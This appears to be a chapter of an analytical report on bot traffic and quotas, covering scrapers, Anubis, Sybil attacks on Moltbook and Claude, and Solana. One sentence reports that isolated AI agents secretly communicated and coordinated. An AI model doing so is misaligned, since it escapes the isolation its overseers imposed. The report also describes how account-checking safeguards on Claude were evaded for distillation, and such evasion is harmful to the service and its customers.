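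Residential proxies make tracing the customer much harder. The request reaches the website from a household's address, the household's device receives it from a relay server, and the proxy company may have sold the access through a reseller. According to Spur, some resellers require only a disposable e-mail address and five dollars in cryptocurrency. The purpose of the scraping isn't always clear either. Scraped pages can go into a model's training data, a search index, or an answer that an agent is preparing at that moment.

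None of these sites has shown that language models chose the requests, and an ordinary crawler could have produced all of the traffic. Some of it may not be deliberate. The FSF's administrators thought that Savannah's visitor behaved like a misconfigured scraper, and Petrillo and Müller note in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that several teams at one large company may each collect the same data without the company keeping track overall. AI agents would be just as hard to throttle, because an owner whose agents rent residential proxies can spread requests just as thinly.

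### Anubis and its puzzle

A site that can't identify scrapers by their addresses can instead make each new visitor do some computation. Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, uses proof of work, the same kind of puzzle that the Portcullis proposal required of senders. Many free software projects have adopted Anubis.

Anubis sits in front of the website and, when a browser first arrives, sends it a string of characters and a small program instead of the page. The program adds a number to the end of the string and applies SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 64 random-looking digits in base 16. It tries new numbers until the result starts with enough zeros. The usual setting has been four zeros. Each digit has a one in 16 chance of being zero, so the browser needs an average of 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts. The browser sends back the number that worked,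 which Anubis can check with a single calculation. Anubis then gives the browser a signed cookie that normally lets it in for a week.

#### What the puzzle costs

Sending a puzzle instead of a page can save the site a lot of processor time. Suppose building a page takes 0.2 seconds of processor time and sending a puzzle takes a thousandth of a second. At 360 requests a second, building every page would keep 72 processor cores busy, while answering every request with only a puzzle would take about a third of one core.

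The scraper's cost is tiny by comparison. If it has to solve one puzzle for each of 1.3 million addresses, and a rented processor core can make two million attempts a second, the job takes about 12 hours on one core. That costs about 60 cents at five cents an hour.

A reader's phone might make 50,000 attempts a second in a browser, so an average puzzle would take 1.3 seconds. The site could make the puzzle harder until the scraper had to pay $1,000 for the same visit, but the reader would then wait more than half an hour. Because the scraper can use faster software than a browser, every increase in difficulty delays readers more than it delays the scraper.

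A scraper spends even less if it can use one cookie for all its requests to a site. In 2025, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy counted about 11,500 sites that used Anubis and calculated that a free cloud server could solve a puzzle for each of them in around six minutes. Anubis can counter this by tying the cookie to an address. The scraper then has to solve a new puzzle whenever it switches to a new home, or stay at one address, where an ordinary throttle can catch it. But switching is still affordable, at 60 cents for 1.3 million homes.

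#### The argument from e-mail

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton had examined the same idea for e-mail in 2004, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*. Senders would have to solve a puzzle for every message, which would be easy for most people but prohibitive for spammers. Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to limit spammers who could solve puzzles on hijacked computers for free. The two results were similar. But records from a large internet provider showed that a puzzle that hard would also stop many legitimate senders from sending as much mail as they already did.

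Their argument applies only partly to websites. An ordinary reader solves one puzzle a week per site, a much lighter burden than one per message. The legitimate users at risk are the heavy ones, such as archives, research tools and well-behaved agents. Free computing on hijacked machines may also matter less here. Popa appears only to relay traffic, so a customer who rents its connections would probably have to solve the puzzles on other machines. But the puzzles take so little computing that having to pay for it is hardly a deterrent.

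In 2006, Debin Liu and Jean Camp answered Laurie and Clayton with *Proof of Work Can Work*, which proposed harder puzzles for senders with bad reputations and easier ones for everyone else. Later versions of Anubis do something similar by scoring how suspicious a request looks. This helps if the site can recognise suspicious visitors, but there is little to score when a request comes from a home address new to the site and is labelled as coming from an ordinary browser.

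#### Whether it works

Anubis has stopped a lot of traffic at some sites. In March 2025, an administrator at GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, reported that only about 3 percent of 81,000 requests over two and a half hours had passed the puzzle. The other 97 percent may have included some people, since those who block JavaScript or give up waiting also fail.

Anubis probably worked more by requiring software that many scrapers didn't have than by making them do extra computation. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anubis works* pointed out that the design assumed bots with limited ability to run JavaScript, and that it was hard to tell how well it worked without traffic figures. Schubert's visitors, which didn't even load images, would presumably have failed the puzzles. But a scraper's developer can add the missing software once and use it everywhere. In August 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit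 site for hosting code, reported that crawlers had learned to solve Anubis's puzzles.

Anubis therefore seems useful against careless scrapers, and it holds off the others for a while. But it makes sites harder for readers to reach, especially those with old phones or without JavaScript. LWN has avoided such tests, and Corbet has looked for defences that readers won't notice.

### Wikimedia's limits for identified clients

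In March 2026 Wikimedia began to offer clients a reason to identify themselves. Tweed (2026), in *New global API rate limits*, announced limits that would apply across all of Wikimedia's APIs, with higher allowances for identified clients. About 33 percent of API requests came from clients that had not identified themselves, and the aim was to reduce that share. Wikimedia published these initial figures, which it described as subject to change:

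| Client | Requests allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| Known only by its network address | 500 |
| Web browser, not logged in | 1,000 |
| Bot that logs in | 10,000 |
| Bot approved by a wiki's community | "Very high" |

The lowest limit, 500 requests an hour per address, would do nothing by itself against a scraper like the one that hit LWN. With 1.3 million addresses, such a scraper could send 180,000 requests a second without exceeding the limit. The higher limits are more useful because they give operators of legitimate tools a reason to identify them. Wikimedia could then cut the anonymous allowance sharply in an emergency while approved bots kept working. The new limits cover only the APIs, so they don't stop anyone from scraping the web pages.

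Some Wikimedia bots give a name and a contact but don't log in. Anyone can copy a name, at least until bots sign their requests cryptographically. Even when names are honest, a throttle that counts by name can treat all of a program's users as one client. OpenRefine, for example, which researchers use to clean up data, gives its developers' contact details rather than the user's. In April, Wikimedia considered counting these bots by address instead. Someone objected that this would be unequal and would differ from how Wikimedia's outer servers count. It would also bring back the original weakness of per-address limits.

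The limits soon affected legitimate users. In the forum thread *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits*, an OpenRefine contributor offered a fix for the services that match researchers' data to Wikimedia's database. It would let them identify themselves properly and so make more requests. The contributor still expected errors to continue, and thought the project should eventually switch to a service hosted on Wikimedia's own cloud, which is exempt from the limits for now.

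Wikimedia also made its official channels more attractive. In June it raised the free allowance on one of its Enterprise APIs, which mainly serve commercial users, from 5,000 to 50,000 requests a month, according to its *Tech News 2026* (2026). Wikimedia does not appear to have updated the 33 percent figure. Even a large drop would be hard to interpret without website figures as well, because clients that disappeared from the anonymous group might have logged in, given up, or gone back to scraping pages.

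## Many accounts under one owner: Moltbook and Claude

Wikimedia gives larger allowances to bots that log in, but a login shows only that a bot has an account, and its owner may have thousands more. Posing as many parties in this way is called a Sybil attack, a name that comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002). The paper argues that an open system can almost never prevent such an attack without help from a trusted authority.

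### Douceur's argument

Douceur modelled a network whose members know each other only through messages. The model favours the defender, since every message arrives, nobody can flood the network, and encryption works. Digital signatures let a member recognise a key it has dealt with before, but they don't show whether two keys have different owners, because anyone can make a second key.

Without an authority, a member can either test newcomers itself or accept those that other members vouch for.

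A useful test requires something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two puzzles in the time an ordinary member needs for one. But members' resources differ, and a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass as ρ members. In the Anubis example, the rented processor core was 40 times as fast as the phone, so it could pass as 40 phones.

Everyone also has to take the test at the same moment. Otherwise one party can take it under any number of names, one after another. Anubis allows this because it tests each visitor on arrival. Suppose a site could somehow test 1.3 million visitors together and gave them the 1.3 seconds that the phone needs on average. A scraper would then need 32,500 cores at once, instead of one core for 12 hours. That would stop somebody with a single computer, but not somebody who could rent cores by the second, because the total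 computing, and so the bill of about 60 cents, would stay the same.

Storage is a partial exception. A member can ask newcomers to store a large file and keep asking for pieces of it, which eventually exposes a party that is storing too few copies. The test only works if the file fills most of an honest newcomer's disk.

Vouching has its own weaknesses. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, q dishonest members can vouch for as many fake identities as they like. If honest members check newcomers at different times, even a single weak party can gain extra identities by showing a different one to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouching for each newcomer, it can get 100 identities.

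Suppose a voting system works as long as fewer than a third of its identities are dishonest. If each dishonest party can present 100 identities, the system is safe only while fewer than about one party in 300 is dishonest.

Douceur concluded that an open system could avoid all this only if its members had nearly equal resources, everyone tested all newcomers at the same time, and each newcomer needed more vouchers than there were dishonest members. Large systems can't meet those conditions.

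The argument allows for an authority that gives each party one identity. Throttles that count by network address already rely on such an authority, since a central organisation oversees how addresses are allocated. Douceur warned that this protection can disappear when something apparently unrelated changes, and residential proxies have since weakened it badly. Douceur also did not explain how an authority would stop anyone from registering twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and that the authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

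The argument also doesn't show that a Sybil attack is always worthwhile. A service can make extra identities hard to obtain, or it can make them useless, as speak-up does by dividing capacity according to bandwidth.

### Counting agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026 and had an AI write its code. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers.

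Within days, Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read the site's database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, sign-up had no rate limit, so anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and the site didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI.

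Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, had tried the loop. The Daily Wire reported that Nagli registered about 500,000 of the 1.5 million accounts, or a third of them, while Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, put the number at 1 million. Without Nagli's accounts, the average falls from 88 agents per owner to 59 if the lower number is right, or 29 if the higher one is.

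Other ways of counting give very different results. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found 55,932 agents that had posted or commented in the site's first two weeks. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 over two months. In March, when Meta was buying the site, Tom's Guide reported that owners had verified just under 200,000 agents through accounts on X (*Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*).

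| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents, around February 1 | 1.5 million |
| Owner accounts, around February 1 | about 17,000 |
| Agents active in the first two weeks | 55,932 |
| Agents active by March 29 | 175,036 |
| Registered agents, March | 2.8 million |
| Agents verified through X, March | just under 200,000 |

Even the 17,000 owners are accounts, and one person can open several. Verification through X has the same weakness because it relies on X as the authority, so it is only as reliable as X's sign-up process.

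Several people can also use one account. The exposed database contained every agent's keys, so anyone could post as any agent until the site fixed the vulnerability. A rate limit applied per key would have counted any such posts against the agent's owner instead of the person posting.

The number of registrations is also a poor measure of load. Nagli's accounts only had to be registered. Li found that four accounts had written 32 percent of all comments in the first part of the study, almost all of them on February 5. But an owner could later use idle accounts to send requests. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* mentions a limit of about 100 requests a minute on Moltbook's API. If that limit applied to each agent separately, an owner with 88 agents could send 8,800 requests a minute, and an owner with 500,000 could send 50 million.

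### The Claude accounts

Creating many accounts for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, takes more than a loop, because Anthropic checks new customers and doesn't sell access in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The alleged aim was distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. The companies wanted Claude to keep working, and Anthropic did not report slower service for other customers.

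The accounts are still useful evidence about quotas, because whoever ran them was trying to get more from a service than one customer could. Anthropic described synchronized traffic from DeepSeek's accounts, which shared payment methods. It suspected "load balancing", which raises throughput and makes each account less conspicuous.

Many of the accounts came from companies that resell access to Claude. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

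Anthropic has made larger accusations since. In a letter to US lawmakers, which Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, summarised, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised Alibaba's total to 151 million between May and July. It also accused Moonshot of passing its own customers' requests to Claude while they thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Dividing Anthropic's figures gives a rough idea of how busy each account was:

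| Activity alleged by Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 in total |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 26 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest period | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million a day | about 860 a day |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | fewer than 6 a day |

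An account with six exchanges a day looks like a person asking occasional questions. Even 860 a day is one every 100 seconds, which a coding agent could easily need. Some accounts may have been much busier than these averages, and exchanges can be short or very long. But if the accounts had shared the traffic evenly, a limit of 1,000 exchanges a day on each would have allowed all of it, and a limit of 20 would have stopped many honest customers first.

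Outsiders can't check the figures against Anthropic's logs, though the company described its methods, which included matching network addresses and request metadata. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and in the February post it argued for export controls on advanced chips. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over what counts as standard industry practice, and Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used when a company applies it to its own models.

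The best-known denial came from China's Ministry of Commerce in the summer, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. The ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had done this and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the statement as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers said evidence for the accusation was lacking. These objections are mainly about what went into a model. Anthropic is in a much better position to count accounts on its own service than to establish what a competitor did with the answers, so the figures on accounts seem more reliable than the conclusions about training.

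### One owner or several

Uren doubts that the US can do much about distillation, because it is a by-product of a larger grey market. People in China who can't buy access directly, including students, professors and software developers, pay resellers for it. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. One operator therefore ran the 20,000 accounts in the largest reported network on behalf of many parties, and a limit on the whole network would have restricted all of those parties.

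If one owner has many accounts, a service that discovers the connection can put them all under a single allowance. Colluding owners are harder to deal with because each is entitled to its own allowance. Suppose 100 companies may each send 1,000 requests a minute to a service that can handle 20,000 in total, which is normally enough because they are rarely busy at the same time. If they agree to use their full allowances at noon, 100,000 requests arrive in a minute, though no company has exceeded its limit. The companies needn't share a bank card, an address or a device, so a search for common ownership would correctly find none. Even a perfect version of Douceur's authority would certify all 100, because each is a real, separate company.

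Collusion can also leave no trace at the service. According to Anthropic, some labs bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from resellers, who often saved them without the users' knowledge. A buyer can collect a lot of material this way without sending any requests, so usage quotas don't limit it.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and joined a common effort. If agents with different owners did the same, a service would face collusion that none of the owners had agreed to.

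### Making accounts more expensive

The simplest remedy for Moltbook would have been a limit on sign-ups. If each network address could create only one account per minute, registering 500,000 agents would take 347 days from a single address, but a little over eight hours from 1,000 rented home addresses.

Moltbook later required agents to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle normally used to keep programs out. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people could solve it by hand or with a language model and then post through the API, so the puzzle didn't ensure that the poster was an agent, let alone that the agent had a separate owner.

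Stricter checks on Claude's customers have had mixed results. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes how phone verification, credit card requirements and live biometric checks each produced a new layer of businesses that help customers evade them. Some intermediaries recruit real people to complete the identity checks, Uren writes. Chinese users still pay as much as 70 to 90 percent below the official price, partly because resellers collect the free credits that come with new accounts. Giving free credits to every newcomer therefore rewards people for creating identities.

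The daily cost of an extra account depends on how long it lasts. A $10 account that lasts 100 days costs its owner 10 cents a day, so 20,000 of them cost $2,000 a day. If the service finds and bans each account after two days, keeping 20,000 running costs $100,000 a day. Sign-up fees and detection therefore work much better together than either does alone. An honest customer pays the $10 only once, unless the service bans that customer by mistake.

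### Limits on linked accounts

A service can also group accounts that share a payment card, device or address and give each group one allowance. This is gentler than a ban, because a customer grouped by mistake is slowed down rather than shut out. It also removes the advantage of extra accounts even when their owner has done nothing dishonest, such as a company whose teams each opened one.

Stopping an owner who uses many accounts depends on linking those accounts to each other. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The first pool had used residential proxies, disposable e-mail addresses and virtual payment cards, which give a service few reliable details for linking accounts.

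Loose rules for linking accounts cause the opposite error: they group accounts that belong to different owners. If account A shares an address with B, and B shares a card with C, a simple rule puts all three in one group. One false match can merge 300 students behind a university's shared address with a reseller's 3,000 accounts. If the group's allowance is 1,000 requests an hour and the service divides it equally, each student gets one request every 3.3 hours.

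On April 9, a programming error at GitHub made all users of Copilot's coding agent share one installation's rate limit, which delayed them. A service that mistakenly matched separate customers to one owner would delay them in much the same way.

### Detecting coordination

Behaviour may connect accounts that share no details. Li looked at 877 Moltbook posts on which at least two of the four busiest accounts had commented. The typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li concluded that one person controlled all four accounts.

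The timing suggests common ownership but doesn't establish it. The accounts mostly commented on new posts, and the busiest wrote about 46,000 comments, nearly all in one day, at a rate of about one every two seconds. Two unrelated scripts monitoring the same list of new posts at that speed would also comment within seconds of each other. Li's own text analysis was evidence against a single operator, because the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. Li suggested there might be several operators, or one who deliberately varied the text.

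The four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1 percent to 0.5 percent after February 5. In a summary, Li attributes the drop to an intervention by the platform. Other accounts partly filled the gap, including one that posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours.

Anthropic looks for similar content as well as similar timing. One request may be harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same ability, suggest a common purpose. This seems a stronger sign than timing alone. But honest agents can also resemble each other. Everyone who uses a popular agent program may send the same opening instructions, and OpenClaw agents typically check Moltbook at regular intervals of four hours or more. Ezaki and colleagues found that agents running on the same model often made the same choice without any contact. A detector that treats similarity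 as evidence of coordination will be least reliable on traffic from such agents.

Small error rates matter because most customers are honest. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts are honest. Anthropic's February post gives no figure for mistaken bans, which makes it hard to judge how much its detection harms honest customers.

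This kind of detection could also catch colluding owners, since it doesn't depend on common ownership. But if they send different kinds of requests, or act together only once, the service may have no pattern to find until the overload has begun. It would also have no clear rule to enforce against customers who each stayed within their contracts.

### Graphs of trust

SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues proposed in 2006, uses relationships instead of behaviour to detect fake identities. It relies on a map in which a line joins two people who trust each other in real life. An attacker can invent thousands of identities and connect them to each other, but must win over a real person for every line into the honest part of the map. If the attacker has few such lines, a long walk along the lines that starts in the honest part will usually stay there. Each member follows walks whose turnings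 are chosen at random and then fixed, and accepts a newcomer whose walks cross its own.

This doesn't contradict Douceur, because the relationships supply information that strangers on a network don't have. The defense assumes that honest members are well connected to each other and that attackers have few lines to them. Even if both assumptions hold, in a simulated network of a million members, SybilGuard could admit nearly 2,000 false identities for each line between the attacker and an honest member. Ten lines could therefore admit about 20,000, as many accounts as the reseller's network in Anthropic's report. A 2008 successor, SybilLimit, reduced the number admitted per line roughly 200-fold.

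The second assumption has not held up well on ordinary social networks. In 2011 Zhi Yang and colleagues studied fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that most had befriended ordinary users rather than each other. Many people accept requests from strangers, so the attackers had many connections to honest users.

Such a method would have even less to work with on Moltbook. In the network of comments that Li mapped, 85.9 percent of first contacts came from an agent replying to a new post in its feed, which requires no trust. Li found only 371 mutual pairs among 22,620 agents, so a stricter rule that required even one mutual contact would have rejected at least 96 percent of the agents, honest or not. A map of the agents' owners might work better, if a service could persuade its customers to reveal whom they trust. Colluding owners would still pass, because they have real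 relationships with each other and perhaps with many honest customers.

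## Solana's bot outages and its turn to fees and stake

Limits on each account fail when accounts are easy to open and a service can't tell who owns them. A service could instead divide its capacity according to something that owners can't increase by opening more accounts, such as money. The blockchain Solana moved toward this approach after trading bots took it offline twice.

### A shared computer with almost free entry

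Solana is a blockchain, a record that many independent computers keep in agreement. The record holds programs as well as balances, and anyone can submit a transaction, which is a signed request to move money or run one of the programs. In effect, Solana is one shared computer with limited capacity.

The machines that run Solana, called validators, take turns as leader. The leader gathers transactions into a block, the next entry in the record, and the other validators vote on it. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it. Stake is the SOL, Solana's currency, that holders lock up in the network.

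An identity on Solana is a cryptographic key, so one owner can create thousands in seconds. The base fee is 5,000 lamports (0.000005 SOL) per signature, according to Helius, a company that provides access to Solana. If a SOL is worth $100, a typical transaction costs a twentieth of a cent. In 2021 the fee did not rise with demand, and a transaction that never got into a block cost its sender nothing. Leaders took transactions in order of arrival. These rules suited trading bots, which are simple agents that usually work without a language model.

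### The token sale of September 2021

At 12:00 UTC on September 14, 2021, Grape Protocol began selling tokens on Solana, first come, first served. Bots flooded the network with transactions as they competed to buy first, and within 12 minutes it had stopped finalising blocks. The load peaked at 400,000 transactions a second, according to a developers' statement in The Block's *Solana blockchain validators restart network after transaction stoppage* (2021). The Solana Foundation's *9-14 Network Outage Initial Overview* called the cause "in effect, a denial of service attack", but the bots' owners wanted tokens and had nothing to gain from an outage.

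Jump Crypto's *Reflections on Solana's Sept 14 Outage* (2021), written by engineers who helped restore the network, explains the failure. Each leader passed the transactions it couldn't process to the next leader, and the queue for them had no size limit, so it filled the validators' memory. Wallets and relay servers also sent failed transactions again. Solana normally runs transactions in parallel if they change different accounts. But one bot's transactions locked 18 accounts, including the program that manages tokens across the network, so other transactions that needed that program had to run one at a time.

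Votes travel in blocks like other transactions, and in 2021 they had no priority, so they got stuck behind the flood of bot transactions. Without enough votes, validators couldn't agree on which blocks to keep. They stored competing versions of the record until many of them ran out of memory and crashed.

Because the network had no owner, validators holding at least 80 percent of the stake had to agree on the last good block and restart from it. They reached 80 percent at 20:19, but the restart failed because the software multiplied the total stake by 100 to calculate a percentage, and the result was too large to store. A second attempt succeeded at 05:30, and the Foundation put the total outage at 17 hours.

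A similar flood a few weeks earlier had slowed Solana only briefly. Jump Crypto suspected that this time too many validators had gone offline for the network to recover by itself. The episode resembles the metastable failures at GitHub and AWS, although the bots kept sending transactions after the network stalled, so the trigger had not fully ended.

### The collectible sale of April 2022

Solana stopped at about 20:30 UTC on April 30, 2022, while bots competed for an NFT, a unique digital collectible, on sale at a fixed price through the Candy Machine tool. The Solana Foundation's *04-30-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report and Mitigation* (2022) reports 6 million transactions a second, with more than 100 gigabits a second reaching individual machines. Too few votes got through, competing versions of the record piled up again, and validators ran out of memory. Block production resumed seven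 hours later, after another coordinated restart.

After the first outage, developers had given votes priority and limited forwarding. The Foundation credited such changes with keeping the network running until requests reached 10,000 percent of September's level, or 100 times as many. That figure is hard to reconcile with the transaction counts, which rose only fifteenfold. It fits better with the increase in data reaching individual machines, since Jump Crypto had measured peaks of just over 1 gigabit a second in September.

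The Foundation found no evidence of an attack and pointed to how the seller had set the price. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody buys, so arriving a millisecond early gains a buyer little. At a fixed price, the first valid request wins something that may be worth far more, and each extra copy of the request improves the odds at almost no cost. Metaplex, which was behind Candy Machine, responded with a "botting penalty" of 0.01 SOL (CoinDesk, 2022), or 2,000 times the base fee.

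### Connections, stake and local fees

The Foundation announced three repairs, each for a different point on a transaction's way into a block.

Senders had been using a connectionless protocol, so leaders had no good way to tell them apart or slow one down. In late 2022, Solana adopted QUIC, a protocol built by Google. Under QUIC, a sender first has to open a connection, which the leader can then limit or close. Triton One, which sells access to the network, gives a typical limit of 200 transactions a second for each connection from a sender without stake. At that limit, 500 such connections can together send at most 100,000 transactions a second.

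A limit per connection has the same weakness as a limit per account, so the second repair reserves capacity by stake. Each leader sets aside 80 percent of its capacity for senders with stake and divides it in proportion to what they hold. If an owner has stake s out of a total S and splits it evenly among k validators, their combined share is

k × (s/k)/S = s/S

The k cancels out, so under this rule an owner with half a percent of the stake has a claim to half a percent of the reserved capacity, whether it runs one validator or 91. Under fair queueing, an owner with 91 identities beside nine other busy users would get 91 percent of the capacity. A validator also needs about 1/50,000 of all stake to count as staked, so if an owner with half a percent splits it evenly among more than 250 validators, they all lose their priority.

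Colluding owners gain nothing by pooling stake either, since their shares just add up, but they can lend it. An official guide, Solana (2024), describes validators selling part of their capacity to the relay servers that carry other people's transactions. This gives ordinary users access to the reserved lane and lets a bot's owner rent priority without buying stake.

Everyone else shared the remaining 500 connections, with at most eight per network address. Triton One calculated that 62 parties could occupy nearly all of them. The service had to keep these connections open to newcomers, and it still relied on counting addresses to limit their use.

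The third repair lets users add a priority fee for each unit of computation they request. The Foundation compared the result to "neighborhood fees", because the price should rise only for the item people are competing for. Transactions that change the same account can't run in parallel, so an account may have ten seconds' worth of work and only one second to do it. The highest bidders go first. A cap limits each account to 12 million of a block's 48 million units, according to Solana Compass, a site about the network. If each purchase of a collectible needs 100,000 units, at most 120 purchases fit in a block, leaving 36 million units for other transactions.

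Solana Compass also reports a criticism of this design. Leaders build blocks continuously and run transactions on several threads, so a high bid that arrives late can still lose to a lower one. This gives bidders a reason to send several copies of a transaction as well as offer a higher fee.

### A price as a congestion signal

Solana's priority fee is a bid, and bidders have to guess what others will offer. Ethereum, another blockchain, adopted a rule in 2021 that sets most of the price automatically. The rule's name is EIP-1559. Ethereum measures computation in gas, and each block has a gas limit and a target of half that limit. If the last block used g units of gas, T is the target and b is the current price per unit (the base fee), the next block's base fee is

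b × [1 + (g − T)/(8T)]

Ethereum's guide *Gas and fees* uses a block limit of 60 million gas, which makes the target 30 million, and a base fee of 0.1 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency). A full block raises the next base fee by 12.5 percent, to 0.1 × (1 + 30/240) = 0.1125 gwei. A block of 45 million gas would instead raise it to 0.10625 gwei. An empty block lowers the fee by 12.5 percent, and a block exactly on target leaves it unchanged.

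Ethereum's base fee signals congestion, as lost packets do in TCP. A TCP sender can ignore a lost packet and keep its rate, but an Ethereum sender can't ignore the base fee, because a transaction that offers less is invalid. Senders can add a tip to be served sooner, which shows how urgent their request is. The network destroys the base fee instead of paying it to validators, so validators can't profit by stuffing blocks to drive it up.

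The rule also makes a long flood expensive. Filling one block at a base fee of 0.1 gwei costs 0.006 ETH. If an attacker fills every block, the base fee passes 10,000 gwei after 98 blocks, or about 20 minutes, and filling the next block costs more than 600 ETH. But other users have to pay the same base fee, which comes to about 0.22 ETH for a simple payment, so an attacker with enough money could still deny them the service for a while.

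### Solana's record since the repairs

No flood of bots has halted Solana since April 2022, though the network has stopped for other reasons. Nelson (2022), in *Solana suffered a four-hour blackout due to a bug*, traced the June 2022 outage to a rarely used type of transaction. Locke (2022), in *Solana back online after latest outage*, reported that a misconfigured machine apparently caused another that autumn. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does Solana Keep Having Network Outages?* (2026) attributes the February 2023 halt to an abnormally large block and the February 2024 halt to a software bug.

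Solana last halted in February 2024. By August 2026, Solana Compass had counted 30 months without another halt, and it credited QUIC and stake-weighted service with ending outages caused by spam. The site promotes its own staking product, so it benefits from this account. Helius dates stake-weighted service to early 2024, so the change can't explain why no flood stopped the network in the nearly two years before that. QUIC, lower memory use and priority for votes may have mattered more.

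Solana did not halt in April 2024, but during a craze for joke tokens, bots sent so much traffic that leaders dropped many users' transactions. The Block's *Solana developers rally to combat network congestion* (2024) quotes Matt Sorg of the Solana Foundation: "The systems in place for fees and stake-weighted transactions aren't being reached." A user could offer a high fee and still fail, because the leader dropped the transaction before checking the fee. Developers had to fix how their software handled QUIC connections before fees and stake weighting could help much.

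Bots also kept sending transactions without knowing whether they would succeed. *Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (2025) examined more than 1.5 billion failed transactions on Solana and found that 58 percent of bots' transactions failed. The most common errors included a price or profit below the minimum the sender had specified. Sending such transactions makes sense for a bot's owner if the occasional success earns enough to cover the fees for the failures.

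Reserving capacity for staked senders proved wasteful. Triton One describes staked capacity sitting idle while other senders competed for the remaining connections, and quotas that slowed staked senders even when the leader was lightly loaded. Agave 4.0, a new version of the main validator software, applies those quotas only when traffic passes 95 percent of the configured maximum. In a three-week test on live machines, traffic never reached that threshold. Developers had also quadrupled the connections open to senders without stake, to 2,000. *Agave 4.0 Patch Notes* (Wong, 2026) gave May 2026 as the target for the software's full release.

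Stake's weakness compared with fees is that a few large holders can gain lasting influence. Around 20 validator identities together held more than a third of the stake in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fidelity research described in EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026). Acting together, they could stop blocks from becoming final, and some of them may share an operator.

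### What bots use and what they pay

Other low-fee networks have had a similar problem without the outages. Rollups process transactions outside Ethereum and record the results on it, which can bring fees down to about a cent. Bots use them for arbitrage, buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. Pending transactions on these networks are private, so a bot can't see a price gap open in time to react and sends transactions blindly. Each one checks prices when it runs, trades if there is a profit, and otherwise stops.

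In 2025, Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* measured how much capacity this takes. One bot on Base, a large rollup, made 12 cents from a successful trade after about 350 attempts that found nothing. Those attempts used 132 million units of gas, while the trade itself could have used as little as 200,000. On another rollup, OP Mainnet, such bots used about 57 percent of the gas and paid about 9 percent of the fees. Per unit of gas, they paid roughly a thirteenth of what other users did.

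More capacity didn't help ordinary users much. Base raised its throughput from 15 to 26 million units of gas a second between November 2024 and February 2025, and bots absorbed nearly all the increase. Flashbots also put the bots' share of Solana's capacity at 40 percent, although it took detailed measurements only on rollups.

Two later measurements gave less uniform results. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* counted all arbitrage of this kind in the first quarter of 2025, including successful trades. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* counted speculative transactions throughout 2025.

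| Share of gas | Base | OP Mainnet | Arbitrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashbots | 56% | 57% | not measured |
| *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* | 51% | 55% | 7% |
| Category Labs | about 25% | not given | about 25% |

The figures use different definitions and periods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but "more than half" seems to describe a peak on certain networks. Flashbots also has a reason to stress the waste, because it is developing an auction to replace this kind of competition. But its test for spam was fairly strict, since a transaction had to check exchange prices at least four times and transfer no tokens.

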